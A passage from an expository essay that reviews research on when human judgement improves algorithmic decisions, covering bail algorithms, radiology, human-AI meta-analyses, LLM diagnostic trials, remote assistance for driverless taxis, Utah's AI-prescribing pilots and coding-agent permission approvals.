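*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, November 2026) is an audit focused on the gap between information and better decisions. It defines "boundary regret" as the loss from keeping the software's original choice after hearing what the person thinks. The average boundary regret over everything the person might say equals the value of advice, an identity Shah and colleagues verified with a computer proof checker.

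Shah and colleagues paired one X-ray program with five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 combinations. They then varied how bad it was to miss a disease compared with treating a healthy patient. If the two errors are equally bad, a patient should be treated when the probability of disease is above 1/2. This threshold falls to 1/6 if missing the disease is five times as bad, and rises to 5/6 if needless treatment is five times as bad.

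Using the radiologists' opinions improved the program's probabilities considerably, and by the same amount whatever the stakes. At a threshold of 1/2, the opinions that most improved the prediction also tended to be more useful for the decision, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. At 1/6, the correlation was about zero. At 5/6, the radiologist's opinion never changed the decision in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of images where the radiologist and the program disagreed most, 97% of the decisions stayed the same.

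A hospital that sends its physicians the cases they know most about may therefore waste their time. Shah and colleagues instead estimate beforehand how likely a physician's opinion is to change the decision and how much that change would be worth. This method chose cases better than the alternatives when many cases were close to the decision threshold. But it needs accurate probabilities. When Shah and colleagues deliberately distorted the probabilities in simulations, the estimate showed a benefit in up to half of the cases that had none.

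### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions provide far more data than these medical studies. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and under New York law the main question is whether the defendant will turn up in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear from each defendant's age, current charges and criminal record.

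Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge notices that 20 of them behave alarmingly in court and jails them. Of the 80 she releases, eight fail to appear. An algorithm trained on the released defendants will estimate the risk at 10% and recommend releasing all 100. If 12 of the 20 jailed defendants would also have failed to appear, the true risk for the group is 20%. The algorithm's estimate is too low because the judge had already jailed the higher-risk defendants, based on behavior that isn't in the records.

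Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the decision system people want to improve. He was commenting on new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating algorithms under these conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so all the judges see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judges release 90 out of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judges release 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90 releases and remove the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If six of those ten had failed to appear, 12 failures remain among 80 releases, compared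 with the strict judges' 15. The researchers can count these failures directly because everyone the algorithm would jail was in fact released, so their behaviour is on record.

However, this comparison tests the lenient judges and the algorithm together. The judges had already jailed ten people, perhaps for reasons the algorithm couldn't see, and the algorithm benefits from those decisions. The method also can't evaluate a rule that releases people whom even the lenient judges would jail.

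Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated most likely to fail to appear, and 56% of those released did fail to appear. This finding relies only on the observed outcomes of released defendants. In a simulation where the algorithm replaced the judges entirely, failures to appear fell by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by 41.9% with no more failures to appear. These estimates depend on assumptions about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but some gain remained even when they were assumed to be riskier than released defendants with similar records.

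The researchers also trained a program to imitate the judges. It predicted whether judges would usually release a defendant with a given record, and decisions based on these predictions were better than the judges' own. When a judge departed from the usual practice, something outside the data must have influenced her. It could have been a relevant fact about the defendant, but on average the departures made the decisions worse. This is good evidence that noise outweighs private information among these judges. It doesn't measure the value of their advice, because software could ignore the noise and use whatever information is left.

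### The judges who gain by overriding

An average can hide a few skilled decision-makers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied individual judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. Their data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

A judge can override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 70% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen the 70%. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency will do exactly as well in this comparison, so a judge will do better only if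 she is better at predicting misconduct.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Angelova and colleagues found some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less strongly to dramatic events.

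These results measure what happens when judges make the final decision. A judge who was reliably wrong would score badly, but software could still use her choices by reversing them, as with the casino's players. Reversing overrides that are no better than random would not improve them.

A court might respond by letting only its best judges override the algorithm, but it would have to allow for luck when picking them. Suppose 50 judges each release 100 defendants against the algorithm's advice, and every defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct. The judge with the best record would probably have a misconduct rate of around 11% by chance alone.

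### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded applicants, but managers could still choose a lower-graded applicant over a higher-graded one. People hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer than people hired without it. Employees left sooner if their manager had overruled the test more often than other managers who had similar applicants to choose from.

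The firms never learned how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers instead of individual choices. Their result doesn't rule out that some exceptions were wise, but it suggests that managers who make many exceptions are, on the whole, following their own preferences or mistaken beliefs, and that the firms would do better to limit managers' discretion.

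The conclusion also depends on what counts as a good employee. A manager might accept someone who will leave the job sooner if that person works faster. Hoffman and colleagues looked for this trade-off among workers whose output the firms measured and found no evidence of it.

The same doubt applies to bail, where a judge may care about more than court attendance. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could also reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, so the judges had not simply been giving priority to preventing violence. But court data don't record whether detention would cause a defendant to lose her job or leave her children with nobody to look after them. If a judge releases her for that reason and she misses her hearing, the study counts the release as a mistake, although the judge may have known the risk and thought it worth taking. Researchers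 can't distinguish a bad prediction from a different goal unless the records show what the person was trying to achieve.

### Records made after the algorithm arrives

Once an algorithm gives recommendations, the records no longer show what people would have decided by themselves. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who reoffends if the algorithm recommended leniency.

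Outside pressure can change how often judges follow an algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The election date, which was not in the defendants' files, influenced their decisions. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

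Software trained on decisions that judges made after seeing its recommendations would partly be learning from those recommendations. To find out what its judges can add, a court would need records from before it introduced the algorithm, or would have to record each judge's decision before showing her the recommendation.

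## Experiments that compare people, algorithms and the two together

In experiments, researchers can give comparable cases to people alone, to software alone and to the two together. The comparison can show what would have happened if a judge or physician had stayed out of a decision, which past records can't.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

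Vaccaro and colleagues use two standards. "Augmentation" means that the combination does better than people alone. "Synergy" means that it does better than the better of people alone and the AI alone. An organisation deciding whether to remove the human needs to compare the combination with the AI alone. The test for synergy makes this comparison when the AI does better than people.

The experiments used different scoring systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower on average.

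| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better party, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
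| Same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Where the AI was stronger, removing the person would have improved the measured results by about half a standard deviation. Creative tasks looked more promising, but they accounted for only 34 of the 370 effect sizes, and their average gain could be due to chance.

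Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks from one study that show how much the relative skill of people and AI matters. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right only 69% of the time. When they classified pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but their analysis doesn't test it directly.

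Comparing the combination with the better party is slightly too demanding, because the researchers identify that party from the results. Suppose people and the AI are both right 70% of the time, and an experiment measures each rate with a standard error of three percentage points. The higher of the two measurements will average about 71.7%, so a combination that was also right 70% of the time would appear about 1.7 points worse. The distortion is much smaller when one party is clearly stronger, as the AI was with the hotel reviews.

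### The 2026 update

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than one in ten of all the effect sizes came from an experiment that also tested the AI alone. The other experiments can show that AI helps people, but not whether the people were still needed.

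Both kinds of result were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work this way in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to mean much. The newer evidence is stronger, but it compares different experiments, and those that divided the work may also have had easier tasks or more suitable participants.

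The automated method could have introduced errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they treat those checks as a sanity test. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

### Who combines the information

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. The theorems about advice instead assume that the software makes the final decision and makes good use of the person's choice.

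The result of an experiment therefore mixes two quantities:

combination − AI alone = value of advice − combining loss.

The combining loss is the difference between the best result anyone could get from both sources of information and what the person achieved. (The equation assumes that the AI already makes the best use of its own data.)

With the hotel reviews, the left side is 69 − 73, or −4 percentage points. The value of advice is never negative, so the combining loss must have been at least 4 points. The loss was 4 points if people's opinions were worthless, but 9 if their opinions were worth 5. We can't tell how large it was from the three accuracy figures. A negative result is a good reason not to let these people overrule the AI, but it doesn't show that their opinions would be useless as input to the AI.

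### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two quantities. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on more than 200,000 X-rays and was given only the image.

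Most of the radiologists read each patient's X-ray once. To see how the same person's judgement changed, the researchers also had 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. Another 35 radiologists read 50 X-rays first without the AI's predictions and then with them.

For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one around the heart. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

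Seeing the history reduced the average error of the radiologists' probabilities by 4%, which is direct evidence that it contained useful information the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly reduce the average error, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions, so they hadn't ignored them. They also took about 4% longer.

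Seeing the AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. On average, these gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

To find out what a better combination could achieve, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula that combined the AI's predictions with estimates radiologists had made with the patient's history but without the AI. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with an abnormality gets a higher score than one without it. The AI alone ranked such pairs correctly 85% of the time and the formula 88%, so using the radiologists' estimates in this way would remove a fifth of the AI's ranking errors.

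### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the radiologists combined their own view with the AI's. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of an abnormality. The best-fitting model was roughly

new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI.

An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1, so the radiologists gave far too little weight to the AI. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

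Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow but still puts this patient's risk at 10%. The AI puts it at 30% because of the same shadow. If she has already considered everything the AI found, she should keep her estimate at 10%. Under the fitted model, she raises it to about 17% because she counts the shadow twice.

Extra information could make radiologists less accurate because double-counting the evidence they share with the AI can move their estimates in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its information but still move their estimates in the right direction.

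Since the radiologists were bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own information, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should handle each case if radiologists continued to do this badly. For lung abnormalities, the answer depends on the cost of missing one. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case, since a radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information perfectly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

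The study measures agreement with five experts, so it can't show whether patients would have been healthier. The history may also have helped partly because the experts saw the same notes. Most importantly, another AI could be given the history that this one lacked, which consisted largely of text and test results that privacy rules make hard to collect for training. A hospital that could give its software the notes might have much less reason to consult the radiologist.

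### Forecasters who average instead of adjusting

The radiologists may have struggled because X-rays are complicated. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, reports a related mistake in a much simpler task. Online participants predicted demand for 20 products. They could see an algorithm's predictions and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

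The participants tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with much the same weights every time. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas, and a shopkeeper knows that a nearby festival will add 40. She should predict 140, but if she averages that with the algorithm's forecast she gets 120, so she has followed the algorithm too closely. The next week there is no festival and the algorithm predicts 100 again, but she has a hunch that sales will be 80. She has no extra information this time, so she should accept the algorithm's forecast. If she averages the two and predicts 90, she hasn't followed it closely enough.

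This habit increased the participants' prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it worked, presumably because they could tell more easily which of their own information the algorithm hadn't used. In a third experiment, encouraging people to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information reduced the error by 34%.

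These results suggest that training and better screens can recover some of the performance lost when people and algorithms are combined. They also support the hidden-state argument more directly than most experiments, because the researchers know what private information people have. But the researchers supplied that information, so the experiments show how people use it, not how often real managers have any.

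### A judge who saw a risk score

Judges in ordinary courtrooms may know things about defendants that no researcher gave them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge chose between releasing the defendant without a deposit and demanding cash bail.

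A risk score used the defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history to predict failure to appear in court, new crime and new violent crime. A fixed formula then turned these predictions into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

The judge's decisions matched the score in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had. However, the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly. A decision counted as wrong if the judge demanded bail from someone who would have behaved well if released without it, or released someone who then failed to appear or was arrested again.

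The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had. The records show how people behaved when the judge released them, even if the score would have required bail. But if the judge required bail and the score would not have, nobody knows how the person would have behaved without it. Fewer than 10% of cases were of this kind, so the range of possible results was still fairly narrow.

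Even at its best, the score alone would have led to needless demands for bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and its rate of wrongful releases was not clearly different. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were clearly better even if a needless demand for bail counted only 0.35 times as much as a wrongful release. For failure to appear, they were clearly better only if a needless demand counted at least 1.63 times as much. None of the weights the researchers tried clearly favoured the score.

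The score was harsher than the judge, so the judge's advantage doesn't necessarily show that the judge had information missing from the score. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. Even if the score had identified all of them, it would also have recommended bail for about another 31% of defendants, who would not be arrested for one. A more lenient cut-off might have removed much of the judge's advantage. The earlier studies of bail records avoided this problem by comparing judges and algorithms at the same release rate, and the algorithms usually did better.

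Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. Newer models might do better, but they still wouldn't have access to anything the judge noticed in the courtroom.

The researchers then looked for the best simple rule for when to show the judge the score. The rule they found showed it only for defendants with high scores on several risks, and reduced wrong decisions by just one percentage point. These figures come from interim data in one county. The version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 reaches the same main conclusions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

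### Trials in which a rule sets the treatment

Medical trials can follow patients after treatment, so they don't need a panel of experts to judge which decisions were right. Two well-known trials tested rules much simpler than modern AI.

Poller, Shiach and colleagues (1998), in *Multicentre Randomised Study of Computerised Anticoagulant Dosage*, randomly assigned 285 patients in five European centres to have their doses of anti-clotting drugs chosen by either a computer program or experienced medical staff. Too low a dose leaves a patient at risk of clots, and too high a dose can cause bleeding. Patients in the computer group spent 63.3% of days in the target range for clotting, compared with 53.2% in the staff group.

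However, physicians set most of the doses in the computer group for the first three weeks. The trial therefore mainly compared dosing by physicians throughout with dosing by physicians and then a computer, which is much like the initiation regimes that Laurendeau and colleagues propose. It supports handing over the dosing at some point, but doesn't show that the program would have done as well from the first day, or that the physicians' early choices helped.

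Guo, Xiang and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement-Based Care Versus Standard Care for Major Depression*, followed 120 outpatients for 24 weeks. Both groups took one of the same two antidepressants. In one group, psychiatrists adjusted the treatment as they saw fit. In the other, they followed a schedule based on regular ratings of symptoms and side effects. Raters who didn't know which group a patient was in judged the results:

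| Outcome | Psychiatrists' judgement | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms at least halved | 62.7% | 86.9% |
| Symptoms almost gone (remission) | 28.8% | 73.8% |
| Average time to remission | 19.2 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

This is a very large difference for a rule with no machine learning in it. But the trial combined the schedule with regular measurement, so it can't separate their effects. Psychiatrists might have closed some of the gap if they had received the same ratings and remained free to choose. The schedule also depended on people for its information, since depression ratings rely largely on what patients say about how they feel.

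Neither trial had a group in which the rule could use the physician's own choice, so the results don't show whether using it would have improved on the rule alone.

### Clinicians and language models

Language models can now handle a much wider range of medical questions than those rules. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written descriptions of difficult cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4, then a leading model, had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

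Most of the loss from combining the two here seems to have come from physicians not using what the model could offer. A second trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2025, tested decisions about patient care instead of diagnosis. Among 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. They did about as well as the model alone, so adding physicians to the model brought no measurable improvement.

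Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how clinicians and a model work together. The clinician and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a comparison of their views. The 70 clinicians were right 75% of the time with ordinary resources. This rose to 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either combination.

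In each of these trials, researchers gave the model a written account of the case. "AI alone" therefore means a model working from information that a clinician had already collected from the patient and narrowed to the details they thought mattered. The physicians had the same account, so they had little opportunity to add information the model lacked. These trials mainly tested reasoning, at which models have continued to improve.

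*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain a description of a medical problem and asked what they would do. When the models received the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who talked to the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than people who didn't use them. They often gave the model incomplete information or didn't pick out the right answer from its suggestions.

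The models in these trials are from GPT-4's generation, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The scores the models achieved without people are therefore best treated as out of date. Newer models may also be better at asking about symptoms that nobody has mentioned.

### The missing fourth group

An experiment that compares physicians alone, AI alone and physicians assisted by AI can show whether a hospital should let physicians overrule its software. The experiment would need a fourth group to show whether the hospital should stop consulting physicians altogether. In this group, the physician would record her choice before seeing the AI's, and the software would make the final decision using both.

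The radiology study comes closest, because its formula combined the AI's predictions with opinions that radiologists had given without seeing those predictions. But the researchers did this calculation afterwards, so it could not affect what the radiologists said. In daily use, radiologists who know that a machine will combine their answers with its own may answer strategically, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and the three-point gain might then disappear.

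## What happens in deployed systems

Companies that run autonomous systems have to decide what to leave to people without waiting for such an experiment. Driverless taxis come closest to the advice-taking agent in the theorems, because the car chooses its own actions but can consult a person who may understand the scene better.

### How a driverless taxi asks for help

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote staff help their driverless vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the answer from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Aurora's remote staff can only give information or advice, and the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

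Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, described much the same arrangement in its own reply. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a pool of remote assistants. An assistant trained for that type of question usually answers it and returns to the pool within seconds. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. Waymo's earlier *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend.

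The car keeps control of the driving while it waits for an answer, and it can reject the answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route.

Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars between questions, and Waymo says that none of them can drive a car remotely. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

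Tesla gives its remote staff more authority. They can advise the car, change its path or, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

The line between advising and driving is disputed. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that supplying even one additional input makes someone a driver. On his view, a Waymo car that requests help arguably drops for a few tens of seconds to a lower level of automation, at which a human is responsible for supervising it. The dispute affects who is to blame if the answer is wrong, but not how valuable the advice is.

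### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although some of the cars will have been parked. The fleet has since grown to about 4,000, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wants 20,000 within 14 months.

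*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the seven companies would tell the senator how often their staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but California's regulator collects some data of this kind. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops in California between July and September 2026 in which Waymo's remote team helped a car. This is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles.

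Waymo told the senator that its cars request help much less often per mile than they used to. But the rate of these stops was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both statements may be true, since they cover different periods and events. Waymo also says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers, so requests may be far more frequent than stops.

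In February, the whole fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. At California's later rate, that would produce about 19,600 stops a week, or one per assistant every 36 minutes. Even if the assistants also answer many other questions, this suggests a small team can serve a large fleet on an ordinary day.

### When every car has the same question

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that from about 5 pm the cars sent far more of these requests than usual, so the answers took longer. Some cars waited at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

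Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area. The car continued by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The CPUC describes stoppages as cars that "are not moving when they should be", but Waymo says the total also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. San Francisco agencies reported long waits for emergency dispatchers and three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response.

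Advice was slow to arrive here because so many cars needed it at once. The purchasing agents delayed one another in the same way, but less severely. A company that sets its staffing by the average number of requests will have too few people whenever a single event leaves hundreds of cars needing advice.

Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out. Sending this information to every car gives the cars more context and replaces hundreds of separate answers from the assistants, just as a sensor for open windows replaces human input to the office climate controller. The assistants are then free to handle questions that differ from one junction to the next.

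### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended, so the law required traffic to wait. The car sent its remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

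This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so their drivers either made the same mistake as the assistant or chose to break the rule.

The incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice, as the senator's office argues. But that assurance was always stronger for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can check whether a suggested route would hit a cyclist its sensors have detected. When it requests help because it can't tell whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

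The senator's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence or was looking at out-of-date pictures. The NTSB reports that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain the error. The preliminary report doesn't give the age of the pictures, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

A car that treats an answer as evidence can avoid some mistakes of this kind. Suppose its software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are on, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", that chance is still about 16%. If passing a bus illegally is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only if the chance is below about 1%, so it should wait and ask a second assistant. If the second assistant independently says "No" as well, the chance falls to about 0.4%, and the car can go.

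The arrangement can also fail because the car doesn't request help. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software after incidents with school buses. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the federal road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The same month, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). If a car is wrongly confident that a lane is open, as KataGo was with its rings, it won't request help, and an assistant who isn't watching can't correct it.

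### What the counts leave out

The number of questions a car sends doesn't measure how useful the answers are. A car might send 100 questions and do exactly what it would have done anyway, or send one and avoid blocking a fire engine. Waymo similarly says in its filing on the blackout that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed help to proceed.

Waymo's safety record doesn't show whether humans can be taken out of the loop either. The company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. But those cars had remote assistants throughout, so the figure compares cars and assistants together with human drivers. There is no comparison group of Waymo cars without assistants.

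The companies could supply much of the missing evidence by having each car record, before a human's answer arrives, what it would do without that answer. The senator asked for something similar, the share of sessions in which human input changes the driving plan, and none of the companies provided it. The companies choose what to publish, and they have an interest in making their cars look independent.

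Some of the assistants' value may also be temporary. Motional, another of the seven companies, says that routes its assistants review can become training data, which should reduce the need for help over time.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is withdrawing physicians from some prescribing decisions in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began in October, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample.

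The early stages can reveal common mistakes. If the AI made a mistake with 3% of patients, and the physicians recognised every mistake, they would have only a 5% chance of finding none among the first 100. After 500 patients without a mistake, they could rule out a rate above about 0.6% with the same confidence. But if the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, they would have a 61% chance of finding none among the first 500. The stages are therefore better suited to mild treatments like these than to drugs with rare but dangerous side effects.

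The change from approval to later review also affects what researchers can learn from the pilot. If a physician rejects a prescription before it is issued, nobody learns how the patient would have done on it. If she objects only afterwards, the patient may already have started the treatment, and the result is then evidence about what happens when the AI acts against her judgement. Such results would help estimate the average outcome E[Y_x | x′], which ordinary medical records lack. But there would be few such cases, only eight if physicians disagreed with the AI about 2% of the 400 patients in this stage.

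The physician's approval is a weaker measurement than her independent choice. She may accept a reasonable prescription that she wouldn't have written herself, or defer to the AI without much thought. The pilot could reveal more if she recorded her choice before seeing the AI's, though she probably has little private information to add, because she hasn't examined the patient.

Utah had already allowed an AI from another company, Doctronic, to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, which makes sense because the drugs carry different risks. Before the launch, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. The figure doesn't show who was right in those four cases or whether the patients recovered. Treating urgent-care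 patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug.

The most useful outcome data would compare patients whose prescriptions needed a physician's approval with similar patients whose prescriptions were issued without it. The stages can't provide a clean comparison because later stages enroll later patients, and the software or the type of patient may have changed by then. Utah could instead randomly assign new patients to prior approval or later review, at least for medicines where a mistake is easy to reverse.

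### Developers who almost always say yes

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They produce a huge number of small decisions, and their makers can record whether the developer approved each one. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests.

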